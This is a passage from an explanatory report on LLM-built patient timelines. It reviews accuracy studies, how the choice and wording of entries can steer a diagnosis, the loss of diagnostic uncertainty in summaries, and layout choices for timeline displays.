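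Designers can't rely on a model to leave a date or an order of events blank when the evidence is missing. Andrew tested this by removing the wording that showed whether a diagnosis came before or after a treatment, without flagging the change. A small clinical language model still answered for all 81 altered notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. An LLM declined to answer more often, but it still gave an order for 27.7% of the notes that no longer showed one. When Andrew instead kept the original wording and added a sentence saying that the timing was missing, both models almost entirely stopped answering. They were evidently responding more to the added sentence than to the evidence. The notes were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to real records.

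### Merging, grouping and linking

The diabetes diagnosis now appears twice, in the clinic's letter of 16 March and in the nurse's note. The software should merge the two mentions into one event, dated 16 March, with links to both documents. The start of the weight loss and the 75 kg measurement come from the same note but are different events. Merging them would lose either the February date or the June weight.

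The faster of two versions of VISTA Architect first uses a program to merge entries from different pieces of the record that cite the same source item. An LLM then handles the doubtful cases. Matching source items can't catch every duplicate, because doctors often describe one event in several separate notes, as with the diabetes.

Notes can also contradict each other. Yao, Goldner and colleagues mention patients who have one note about stopping a treatment because of side effects and another with a plan for three more cycles. Andrew recommends keeping a history of such revisions, including what replaced what and when. If the invented patient's doctor later replaces "mechanical back pain" with another diagnosis, the old one should stay on the timeline with the date of the change, because it explains why nobody ordered a scan in January.

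Next, the software groups events into phases. VISTA Architect uses background, diagnosis, each line of treatment, and care after active treatment has ended. It places a scan that shows the tumour growing in the phase of the treatment that was stopped as a result. This works well at a tumour board, where everyone already knows that the patient has cancer. The invented patient has no single diagnosis to group events around. Grouping them by the diagnoses already on record would put the back pain under one heading and the raised HbA1c under another, which recreates the separation between clinics that the timeline was meant to overcome. Plain periods, such as "before January" and "since January", are safer.

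*RadTimeline* (Zhou, Yetisgen and Ostendorf, 2026) uses a grid to follow each abnormality over time. Each column is a chest scan or X-ray, and each row follows one finding, such as a nodule in the right upper lung. An LLM extracts the findings from each report, writes a list of row names and assigns each finding to a row. GPT-4o scored up to 84 on a 100-point measure of agreement with human grouping when it used row names it had generated, and 70 to 72 without row names. Two medical students scored 82 against each other.

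The test covered only ten patients, and the model was grouping findings that people had already corrected. The students also disagreed about some groupings. One put low lung volumes and shadows at the base of both lungs in the same row, and the other separated them. Whether software has wrongly merged two findings can therefore be a matter of opinion.

A source link identifies where an entry came from but doesn't guarantee that the model understood the passage, and it protects patients only if clinicians open it. For the invented patient, the finished timeline looks like this:

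| Event date | Event | Note date | Source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | New back pain; weight 82 kg | 12 January | Physiotherapy note |
| 12 January | Recorded diagnosis: mechanical back pain | 12 January | Physiotherapy note |
| February (approximate) | Weight loss begins, by the patient's account | 8 June | Blood pressure clinic note |
| 9 March | HbA1c 61 mmol/mol (39 a year earlier) | 10 March | Laboratory result |
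| 16 March | Recorded diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | 16 March | Diabetes clinic letter; blood pressure clinic note |
| 8 June | Weight 75 kg, 7 kg less than on 12 January | 8 June | Blood pressure clinic note |

### How accurate VISTA Architect is

Kiiskinen and colleagues tested the system on 1,180 patients whom Stanford's chest cancer tumor board had discussed. For each patient, they asked it for 15 facts that the board usually needs, including the diagnosis, any spread of the cancer, previous surgery, current treatment and allergies. The system gave 17,063 correct answers out of 17,700, or 96.4%, which leaves about one wrong answer for every two patients.

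Two of the 15 facts were date of birth and sex, which the system got right every time. Without them, accuracy was 95.9%. The system was least accurate on the date of the last CT scan, at 92.1%, often because it confused scans done at Stanford with scans done elsewhere. In a made-up example, the system reports a CT from August and misses one that another hospital did in November.

On a random subset of 30 patients, the researchers compared VISTA Architect with a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieval system used BM25, a search program that matches words rather than meaning, to find at most 20 passages per question. It answered about 67% of questions correctly, compared with 96.9% for VISTA Architect.

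| Fact | VISTA Architect | Retrieval with GPT-4.1 | Retrieval with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Previous surgery | 96.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Spread of the cancer | 96.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Radiation therapy | 100% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Lymph node involvement | 96.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 56.7% | 60.0% |

Retrieval has trouble with facts that change, because a good match may be out of date. A search for "metastatic disease" can return a 2023 report that rules it out, a suspicious scan from 2024 and a biopsy request from 2025, but miss the biopsy result if the pathologist used different words. The LLM then has to infer the patient's current state from these fragments, even though a later note that wasn't retrieved may override them.

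Some of the gap must come from the crude search, though, not just from facts that change over time. Retrieval got the date of birth wrong in at least 40% of patients, even though a date of birth never changes. Retrieval with GPT-5 also matched VISTA Architect on lymph node involvement, which does change. Kiiskinen and colleagues call the comparison coarse, and they haven't yet tested the system against better search methods or a model that reads the full record.

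GPT-5, which had helped to produce the answers, also did most of the grading. It compared the answers with the patient's basic details, surgery dates and the last 120,000 characters of the record. One patient's record ran to 16 pieces of about that length. Under the grading instructions, an answer of "not documented" got full marks if the grader found no documentation. If the system missed an allergy mentioned only in an old note, the grader could have missed it too and marked "not documented" as correct.

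A clinician checked 480 of GPT-5's grading decisions against the charts of 30 patients, agreeing with 95.4% of them and remaining uncertain about the rest. GPT-5 had caught all six of the system's mistakes in this sample. That is encouraging, but six is a small number, and a grader that catches only 61% of mistakes would still catch all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

The 96.4% is the accuracy of 15 answers, not of the timeline entries. Kiiskinen and colleagues haven't yet compared the system's event dates with those from a manual chart review, and they didn't count missing entries. They also haven't tested whether tumor boards make different or better decisions with the system.

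### Results from other systems

A study from the health technology company Tempus comes closer to measuring missing entries. Pandi Selvaraj, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Records to Timelines*, gave the full records of 763 cancer patients to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that can take in very long texts. A typical patient had 139 documents, and the model reduced the text by about 96%. People had already extracted 3,839 facts from the same records by hand. GPT-4o then judged whether each fact was in the timeline:

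- 76.3% were there and accurate.
- 17.3% were missing.
- 5.3% didn't match what the people had found.

Missing facts were thus about three times as common as wrong ones. Pandi Selvaraj and colleagues say that many facts were missing because the human extractors followed rules that the model never received, such as which date counts as the date of diagnosis. They may well be right, but a hospital can't tell from this explanation how many of the roughly 660 missing facts a doctor would have needed.

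The RadTimeline experiment found fewer omissions and more clutter. GPT-4o missed 5% to 6% of the lung findings, and 15% to 25% of the findings it listed were unnecessary. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, missed 3%, but 32% to 40% of the findings it listed were unnecessary. For a timeline without a diagnosis, clutter is usually the less serious fault because a doctor can see it. The true share of missed findings could be higher, though, because the annotators created the reference list by correcting Llama's draft, and people who start from a machine's draft may overlook what it left out. The annotators added only three missing findings in total, all from one report.

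Competitions on chemotherapy timelines use a stricter test. In these "shared tasks", several teams build systems for the same data and the organisers score them. Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the 2025 Shared Task on Chemotherapy Treatment Timeline Extraction*, give the example of a note that lists two drugs, carboplatin and Taxol, and two dates. The correct output has four entries, one for each drug on each date. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the system's entries that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct entries that the system found):

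F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best system in 2025 scored 67.8% when working from raw notes. *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which an LLM extracts treatments from each note separately and an ordinary program then standardises the dates and combines the results. The official score averages two figures, one of which includes patients who had no chemotherapy and whose correct timeline is therefore empty. Among patients who had chemotherapy, the system scored 60.8%.

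The best score in 2024 was 70%, but that year a treatment counted as correct if the system put it in the right month. In 2025 the date had to match exactly. The organisers' unchanged baseline system fell from 58% to 45.9% under the new rule, so roughly 12 points of its earlier score came from dates that were close but not exact. The right month is good enough for many decisions, but not when a doctor needs to know whether a rash began before or after a particular infusion.

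Finding the events can be harder than dating them. The system built by Yao, Goldner and colleagues scored 93% when people had already marked the drugs and time phrases in the notes. When it had to find them itself, it scored between 40% and 69%, depending on the type of cancer. In both cases, a date counted as correct if the month was right.

A hospital's data tables can help with dates, but they don't replace the notes. Kumar and colleagues examined 8,439 events that an LLM had extracted from discharge summaries. Only 33.5% had a good match in the hospital's tables, and 35.1% had no match. The unmatched events included symptoms such as a day of chest pain. Adding the tables hardly changed how many events the systems found. It improved timing slightly for some models, though only one of the 12 timing comparisons showed a clear gain.

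The best of the six models that Kumar and colleagues tested missed about half of the events that human annotators had listed. The annotators included very small details, such as a patient's denial of a symptom, so this doesn't mean that the model missed half of the important history. More worryingly for the invented patient, 37% of the missed events contained a number, as a weight does, compared with 18% of the events the model found.

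| Source | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiiskinen and colleagues | 15 facts for each of 1,180 patients | 96.4% correct |
| Pandi Selvaraj and colleagues | 3,839 facts from 763 patients | 76.3% accurate, 17.3% missing, 5.3% mismatched |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lung findings in 10 patients | 5% to 6% missed by GPT-4o |
| Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues | Cancer drugs with exact dates | Best F1 67.8% |
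| Kumar and colleagues | Detailed events in 40 discharge summaries | At most 49% found |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because each study counted different things and some used models that are now well out of date. They do show buyers that scores depend heavily on the task. Systems do best when asked for a fixed list of facts and worst when asked to recover everything that happened.

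### Typical faults and how to notice them

Four faults account for most of what can go wrong with an entry. They differ in how easily a reader can spot them:

| Fault | Example in the invented patient | What the reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The weight loss starts on 8 June instead of in February | Events in an impossible order, or many old events on the date of one letter |
| Merged events | January's back pain joins a strained back from 2019, so new pain looks old | One entry with source links years apart |
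| Split event | The diabetes diagnosis appears in March and again in June | Two nearly identical entries |
| Missing entry | The June weight isn't there | Usually nothing |

The wording of the notes causes many of these faults. Yao, Goldner and colleagues found that their software missed drugs when the date was in a heading several sentences earlier. It also left out a drug because the doctor had written "we had attempted to treat him", which makes it unclear whether the patient received it. Another patient's skin cancer timeline included chemotherapy that was for leukaemia. The drug and date were correct, so a reader who checked only those would have missed the error.

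A reader can sometimes tell that an entry is missing. If the timeline shows a check-up after surgery but no surgery, something is missing. If the June weight were missing, the other entries would not reveal it.

### Faults in a timeline of 40 entries

Suppose that a timeline has 40 entries and each has a 96% chance of being correct. The expected number of faulty entries is:

40 × (1 − 0.96) = 1.6

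The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%, so about four out of five such timelines would contain at least one fault. One of VISTA Architect's timelines had 158 events, which at the same accuracy would mean about six faults.

CliniCIRCA provides a better basis for estimating the accuracy of timeline entries than VISTA Architect's headline result of 96%, which measures the accuracy of answers. Zhang and colleagues had people, including two psychiatric clinicians, review 15,891 events from 52 discharge summaries, and the reviewers corrected 629 of them (4.0%). The correction rate may be higher for a full record, because the system never had to merge events from different documents.

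The calculation also assumes that every entry is equally likely to be wrong, although "since February" is harder to date than a laboratory result. The 20% figure assumes that faults occur independently, but they probably cluster. If the software misdates an operation, it will also misdate everything it dates relative to that operation. The average would still be 1.6, but more timelines would be free of faults and a few would have many. The calculation also treats all faults alike, whether the software has misdated a flu jab or a biopsy.

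Above all, it doesn't account for missing entries. If the software had missed 17.3% of the relevant facts, as in the Tempus study, a complete timeline would have had about 48 entries instead of 40 (40 / 0.827), so about eight would be missing. This combines figures from different systems, and some of the Tempus omissions were probably harmless. But it suggests that a hospital that checks only the entries on the screen could overlook most of the faults.

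Software can look for some missing entries by comparing the timeline with the hospital's tables. The faster version of VISTA Architect does this for scans. If the tables show a scan and the timeline has no matching entry within three days of it, an LLM checks whether the scan took place and adds it if so. A hospital could do the same for weights, which would recover the 75 kg if the nurse had also typed it into a measurement field. The check wouldn't recover that the weight loss began in February, because the nurse recorded that only as free text.

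## Keeping hidden conclusions out of the timeline

A timeline can steer the doctor towards one diagnosis even when every entry is correct, with the right date and a working source link. The choice of events, their wording, their grouping and any highlighting can all have this effect.

### Two accurate timelines of the same patient

Suppose the invented patient's record also contains details that a timeline could reasonably show or leave out. The back pain began after the patient moved furniture, and the physiotherapist's exact words were "likely mechanical back pain". The patient smoked until 2015 and has a sister with type 2 diabetes. Liver blood tests on 9 March were normal. On 16 March the diabetes clinic gave diet advice as well as tablets.

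One tool might show this:

| Group | Event date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Family history | Sister has type 2 diabetes |
| Diabetes | 9 March | HbA1c 61 mmol/mol; liver tests normal |
| Diabetes | 16 March | Type 2 diabetes; tablets and diet advice |
| Diabetes | 8 June | Weight 75 kg, down 7 kg, after diet advice |
| Back | 12 January | Mechanical back pain after moving furniture |

Another might show this:

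| Event date | Event |
|---|---|
| Until 2015 | Smoker |
| 12 January | New back pain at age 63; weight 82 kg |
| February | Weight loss begins |
| 9 March | HbA1c 61 mmol/mol, up from 39 a year earlier |
| 8 June | Weight 75 kg: 8.5% of body weight lost in 21 weeks |

In the first version, the weight loss looks like the result of the diet. This version doesn't show that the loss began in February, before the clinic gave any advice, and it omits the physiotherapist's "likely". The second version looks like a case of cancer. It leaves out the furniture, the sister, the diet advice, the normal liver tests and both recorded diagnoses.

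A doctor could confirm almost everything in either version by opening a note. Checking entries one at a time would therefore catch the missing "likely" but not the timeline's overall slant.

The second version might prompt a scan that this patient should probably have, but a tool that arranged every record to bring out a possible cancer would also alarm the doctors of many patients who have only diabetes and a sore back. If a hospital wants a cancer warning, it should show one openly, apart from the timeline. It can then count how many of the warnings turn out to be right, which is hard to do when they are only implied by the choice of entries.

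### Evidence that true facts can steer doctors

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before a doctor saw them, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits that entry mentioned heart failure. A blood clot in the lung can also cause breathlessness, so Ly and colleagues measured how often doctors tested for one. The figures below are adjusted for differences between patients.

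| | Nurse's entry mentioned heart failure | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested for clots less often, and later, when the entry mentioned heart failure, even though clots turned out to be about equally common in the two groups. The evidence for the difference in testing is much stronger than for the difference in emergency diagnoses, which rests on only about two patients in the smaller group.

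However, the nurses didn't mention heart failure at random. Some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that they thought their heart was the problem, which would affect testing whatever the nurse wrote. Ly and colleagues can't rule this out. They suggest showing doctors symptoms rather than diagnoses, but a timeline can't leave out diagnoses, because a doctor needs to know that a patient has heart failure. Even so, the finding is another reason not to group entries under recorded diagnoses.

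In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis and the distracting detail was prostate cancer surgery five years earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without such a detail, 0.17 with it at the end of the case and 0.11 with it at the beginning. The difference between beginning and end could be due to chance, so the evidence that the detail lowered accuracy is stronger than the evidence that its position mattered.

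The effect may have been larger because the students had little clinical experience and were told to work fast and that first impressions are often correct. The result is still awkward for designers because any sensible timeline would include a past cancer, and no set of entries will suit every patient.

Goodman, Yi and Morgan applied this concern to AI summaries in JAMA in January 2024. They argued that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine, they found no comprehensive standards for such summaries, only a general recognition that they should be accurate and concise.

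EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes how Goodman and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to summarize a few documents. When they repeated the same prompt on the same document, the summaries listed different conditions and stressed different parts of the history. Summaries of a patient's earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. When summarizing a chest X-ray report that mentioned chills and a dry cough, the model added "fever", which might be enough to make a doctor think of pneumonia.

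These examples come from an old model and don't show how often such changes occur or whether they alter doctors' decisions. But they point to a risk that the software will produce something close to the first timeline if the invented patient's doctor types "new diabetes, please summarise".

### What AI summaries leave out or change

In a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital unit, a system called MedAgentBrief used Gemini 2.5 Pro each night to draft summaries of patients' stays. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports the results, published in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Physicians used the AI's text for 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and made-up content in 2%. They judged that 88 of the summaries had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate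 harm.

Some items were missing because they happened after the overnight draft or because the results were stored outside the notes, and others because the model failed to identify them as important. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's list of typical omissions, which includes "diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". The researchers add that physicians could spot the omissions on review and that none changed an immediate decision.

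That is less reassuring for a timeline, because the Stanford physicians were reviewing summaries of their own patients. A family doctor who opens an unfamiliar record may not know that a colleague was weighing two diagnoses, and so has no reason to look for the second. The Stanford physicians also gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they had chosen to use and only 7% of the rest, so the overall omission rate could well be higher than 25%.

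A summary may present an uncertain diagnosis as definite. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three LLMs 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". When the models wrote handover summaries for clinicians, they preserved the original level of certainty for only 43% to 46% of the conditions they included, and stated 38% to 42% as definite. Even when told to preserve doubt, they kept the original level for only 56% to 63% and stated 24% to 29% as definite. These figures are approximate because a program picked out the phrases, and human reviewers found it right about 82% of the time.

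Du and colleagues also asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify such phrases directly, and it was right 78% of the time. It could often recognise doubt but lost it when condensing a text, which is a good reason for the software to copy a clinician's wording instead of paraphrasing it.

Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes add doubt more often than they remove it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the final versions. Changes to the wording of existing sentences made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. One possible reason is that AI drafts are overconfident on balance, but clinicians may also add cautious words to protect themselves legally.

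A short phrase can carry a conclusion. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. The dose actually went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the next blood test hadn't taken place yet. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate", a mistake that could lead to the wrong treatment. Accurate wording can also be loaded. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students about the language of notes, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain", a phrase that invites the reader to doubt the patient.

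Human summaries aren't a neutral standard either. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians compared one-line summaries of 99 visits without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's version in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. The AI's summaries were often more inclusive and neutral, while the physicians' had more nuance but sometimes lacked key details. News summaries seem to differ. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that LLMs often framed stories through selective emphasis more than human writers did.

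### When the record already contains AI-written notes

AI tools now write some of the notes that timeline software will read. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when such a note contains a possible diagnosis that nothing else supports. In their example, a doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" only because a cancer patient keeps asking about it. An AI may take this to mean the doctor is actively considering a recurrence.

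The experiment used records from 300 hospital stays and worked as follows:

1. An LLM reworded a passage in the record without changing its meaning.
2. It then made a second version of the passage that also mentioned, as a possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record.
3. Another LLM, the "reader", wrote a summary of the hospital stay from each version.
4. An evaluating LLM checked whether the added diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

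With the main reader model, the added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 32.4) when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% (10.9 to 22.2) when it was one that rarely does. The difference between these rates could be due to chance. With five other reader models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those would not have noticed the problem.

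The two readers that scored highest for accuracy on the original records carried over the most added diagnoses. Their task was to summarise the record, which now contained a possible diagnosis. If a clinician had really suspected the disease, leaving it out would have been a mistake. A better summariser therefore won't necessarily keep added diagnoses out of the timeline.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. Du and colleagues found that models turned possible diagnoses into confirmed ones far more often, even though both studies' prompts told the models to preserve doubt. Liu and colleagues' newer models may explain the lower rate, but so may their inserted diagnoses, which mostly had formal titles from a coding system and may be easier to preserve than a doctor's hurried phrase. Until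 someone runs both tests on the same models, a buyer shouldn't assume that the lower figure applies to real notes.

An unsupported diagnosis also has another chance to spread each time a new summary is written. If five later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of including it, at least one would include it in 76% of cases (1 − 0.754⁵ ≈ 0.76). The real figure would be lower if the chances are not independent, and they probably aren't, because a passage included in one summary is likely to appear in the next. Liu and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds of summarizing.

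The records come from MIMIC-III, a database that predates LLM-written notes, and the insertions were artificial. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of them and considered only 14 truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 had carried over, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team had deliberately chosen equal numbers of insertions that did and didn't carry over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported insertions carry over.

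In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues padded the records with AI summaries of earlier notes. When the summaries made up half of the text, the main reader's output scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when the padding was copied from human notes. Having an AI reword the copied notes caused no measurable additional harm, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

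### Rules for content and wording

The hospital should set the inclusion criteria before the software reads any record. The criteria might cover every recorded weight, new diagnosis and change of medicine, and the software should apply them whatever the doctor suspects. Without written criteria, LLMs disagree about what is important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of details from consultations. The models' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, but between a different pair of models.

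A fixed list also makes missing entries easier to find. Fox and colleagues removed facts from notes and asked LLMs to assess the result. The models scored 0.50 to 0.63 at telling an incomplete note from the complete version, where 0.5 is chance. They did much better with added or altered facts, scoring 0.79 to 0.94. Listing the facts first and then looking for each one in the note improved the detection of omissions, but still caught only 25% to 37% of the incomplete notes, depending on the method, and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of complete ones.

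Fixed criteria make the timeline longer, and it can still lack something nobody thought to list. The method in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) could supplement the criteria. It trains a model on old hospital summaries to predict which details clinicians include, then uses the model to find details that AI summaries lack. It found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents a summary. But a model trained on doctors' habits will probably overlook the same things they do. If doctors seldom mention a routine weight from a blood pressure clinic, the model may not flag its omission.

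The timeline should show each recorded diagnosis with its original certainty and its author. A doctor who reads "Likely mechanical back pain (physiotherapist)" can see that the diagnosis was provisional and came from someone assessing a painful back. The exact words take up more space, though, and two clinicians may mean different things by "likely".

Naming the author may also lend authority to a mistake. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested this on LLMs by giving them a wrong diagnosis and changing only the description of its source. The LLMs' final accuracy was 64.9% when the advice was attributed to a clinician and 71.8% when it was attributed to a layperson. Doctors may react differently, but the software that builds the timeline is usually an LLM and may have the same bias.

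Relevant normal results belong on the timeline because a list of only abnormal ones makes any patient look ill. But it is hard to decide which results are relevant without having a diagnosis in mind. One solution is a mechanical rule, such as showing the last normal value before each abnormal one and the other results from the same blood sample. This would include the earlier HbA1c of 39 and the normal liver tests. The rule adds clutter, and the liver tests may reassure some doctors too much, since a patient with a pancreatic tumour can have normal results.

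The timeline should also show gaps. An empty stretch may mean that the patient was well, went to another hospital or has notes that the software never received. A line such as "No weight recorded between 12 January and 8 June" lets the doctor find out which applies. But the wording of a gap can imply a conclusion. "No follow-up for back pain" suggests neglect, so "back pain not mentioned after 12 January" is better because it only describes the notes. To limit the number of these lines, the software could report gaps only for items on the inclusion list.

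The timeline should not present a finding as absent when it was simply not recorded. Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, is a common sign of a pancreatic tumour. If no note mentions it, "no jaundice" would be false reassurance, because clinicians may not have looked for it. The timeline should include "no jaundice" only if a clinician wrote that. Marking findings as "not recorded" also adds lines, most of which won't matter.

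The same principles apply to the wording of individual entries:

| In the record | Avoid | Write |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely mechanical back pain" | Mechanical back pain | "Likely mechanical back pain" (physiotherapist) |
| Two weights and no explanation | Unexplained weight loss | Weight 75 kg, 7 kg less than on 12 January; no cause recorded |
| Diet advice in March, lower weight in June | Weight loss due to diet | Two separate entries, each with its date |
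| No mention of jaundice | No jaundice | Jaundice: not recorded |

Finally, the tool should label AI-written sources and, where it can, trace each claim to a measurement or to the person who first made it. If an AI draft mentions possible pancreatitis and two later notes repeat it, software that merges the mentions will produce one entry with three source links. The entry will look well supported, although the claim came from a single AI draft.

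Labelling is hard because records don't always identify AI text, and a draft that a clinician has edited and signed is partly the AI's work and partly the clinician's. Doctors may also dismiss accurate notes because of the label. Leaving out AI-written notes would be worse, since an AI-drafted note of a consultation may be the only record of what the patient said. The padding experiment suggests that labels should distinguish AI summaries of older notes from AI-drafted notes of new consultations. The software can usually skip the summaries and read the original notes, but it needs the notes of new consultations.

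Under these rules, the invented patient's timeline might look like this:

| Event date | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2015 | Smoker | Diabetes clinic |
| 12 January | New back pain after moving furniture; weight 82 kg | Physiotherapist |
| 12 January | "Likely mechanical back pain" | Physiotherapist |
| February (approximate) | Weight loss begins, by the patient's account | Blood pressure clinic nurse |
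| 9 March | HbA1c 61 mmol/mol (39 a year earlier); liver tests normal | Laboratory |
| 16 March | Type 2 diabetes; tablets and diet advice; sister has type 2 diabetes | Diabetes clinic |
| 8 June | Weight 75 kg, 7 kg less than on 12 January; no cause recorded | Blood pressure clinic nurse |
| Gaps | No weight recorded between 12 January and 8 June; back pain not mentioned after 12 January; jaundice not recorded | Software's search of the notes |

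This version may be less likely to prompt a scan than the one that suggested cancer, because it also includes the innocent explanations: the furniture, the family history and the diet. But the doctor can now see that the weight loss began before the diet advice, which neither of the slanted versions showed.

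## Laying out the timeline and making each entry checkable

The last version of the invented patient's timeline has eight rows, and a doctor can read it as a plain list. One of VISTA Architect's timelines has 158 events, and at that length the layout determines which entries a doctor sees together. The doctor also won't open the source of every entry, so the designer has to make checking quick and direct the doctor to the entries where checking matters.

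### One list or parallel tracks

Plaisant, who helped develop an early timeline display for medical records, lists three ways to show a personal history: a chronology in text, separate tables for each type of event, and a graphic. In a long text chronology, dozens of rows may separate the January weight from the June one. Separate tables put the two weights together but split them from the diabetes treatment that started in between. A graphic with parallel tracks avoids both problems by giving each type of event its own row above a shared calendar:

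| Track | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | New back pain (12th) | Weight loss begins (approximate) | | | | |
| Weight | 82 kg (12th) | | | | | 75 kg (8th) |
| Blood tests | | | HbA1c 61 (9th) | | | |
| Recorded diagnoses | "Likely mechanical back pain" (12th) | | Type 2 diabetes (16th) | | | |
| Treatment | | | Tablets, diet advice (16th) | | | On tablets (8th) |

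The doctor can find the weight loss on its track and check the tracks above and below to see that it began before the diet advice. Each track holds one type of data, because grouping entries by recorded diagnosis would separate the back pain from the diabetes again.

The shapes and colours on a graphic can also imply things that the record doesn't support. A solid bar from March to June on the treatment track would suggest that the patient took the tablets throughout, but the record has only a prescription and a nurse's remark three months later. Two dots with a dotted line between them would be more accurate. Drawing the weight track in the colour used for diabetes would suggest that diabetes explains the weight loss.

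The time scale matters because a record can cover decades. If a chart 1,500 pixels wide covers 30 years, the five months of this illness take up 21 pixels, and the back pain, the diabetes and the weight loss blur together. If it covers only the last 12 months, the same five months take up 625 pixels. The doctor therefore needs to be able to zoom, and a thin strip showing the whole history should stay on the screen so that a heart attack in 1998 remains visible.

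The vertical scale can exaggerate or hide a change. A fall from 82 to 75 kg looks trivial on an axis from 0 to 150 kg and drastic on one from 74 to 83 kg. A fixed rule, such as running the axis from 20% below the patient's first weight to 20% above it, at least scales every patient's chart the same way.

Most designs save space by showing details only when the user asks for them. A dot on the chart might show "75 kg" when the doctor points at it and open the nurse's note when the doctor clicks. This works for details the doctor already wants, but the physiotherapist's "likely" should be visible from the start because nobody will look for it.

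Filtering by problem is riskier. A doctor who filters for diabetes will see the HbA1c result and the tablets but not the back pain, and so will miss the combination that makes a tumour more likely. The software could fade the other entries instead of hiding them, and switch the filter off when the doctor closes the record. But faded entries still clutter the screen, and reducing clutter is partly why the doctor used the filter.

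### Showing uncertain dates

Zhang and colleagues use four date labels in CliniCIRCA, and a timeline can show the events under each label differently. A dot can mark an exact date, and a pale bar can cover the whole period that an approximate date allows. Events from some unknown time before a hospital stay can go in a band at the left edge. Events that the software can't date at all belong in a list beside the chart, so that they don't appear at a false date.

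For the invented patient, the bar for the start of the weight loss would run from 1 to 28 February, ending before the diet advice of 16 March, so the order is clear even though the exact date isn't. If the nurse had written "since early spring", the bar would run across 16 March, and the doctor could see that either might have come first. A text list can't show this doubt as easily because one row has to go above the other.

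### What earlier displays achieved

Graphic summaries of patient records are older than most electronic records. *Graphical summary of patient status* (Powsner and Tufte, 1994) proposed laying a page of small plots over the traditional record to show the course of an illness and the response to treatment. Tufte, a specialist in the design of graphics, later preferred sparklines, which are line graphs about the size of a word. *Graphical summaries for medical patients* (Tufte, 2011) recommends marking the normal limits on them.

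A reader objected that one of their displays still printed an insulin dose after the treatment had stopped, and said it should print zero (O'Neil 2001, *Graphical displays for monitoring medical patients*). Powsner, a physician, replied that doctors might take a zero to mean that no insulin was on order, when hospital patients with diabetes usually have a back-up dose available. He also gave the example of a patient who had a normal haemoglobin result last week and comes in today with stomach pain. Last week's result is probably still about right, unless the patient has been vomiting blood all morning. Powsner thought old values belonged on the plot but was unsure whether to print them separately as numbers, since a printed number can look current.

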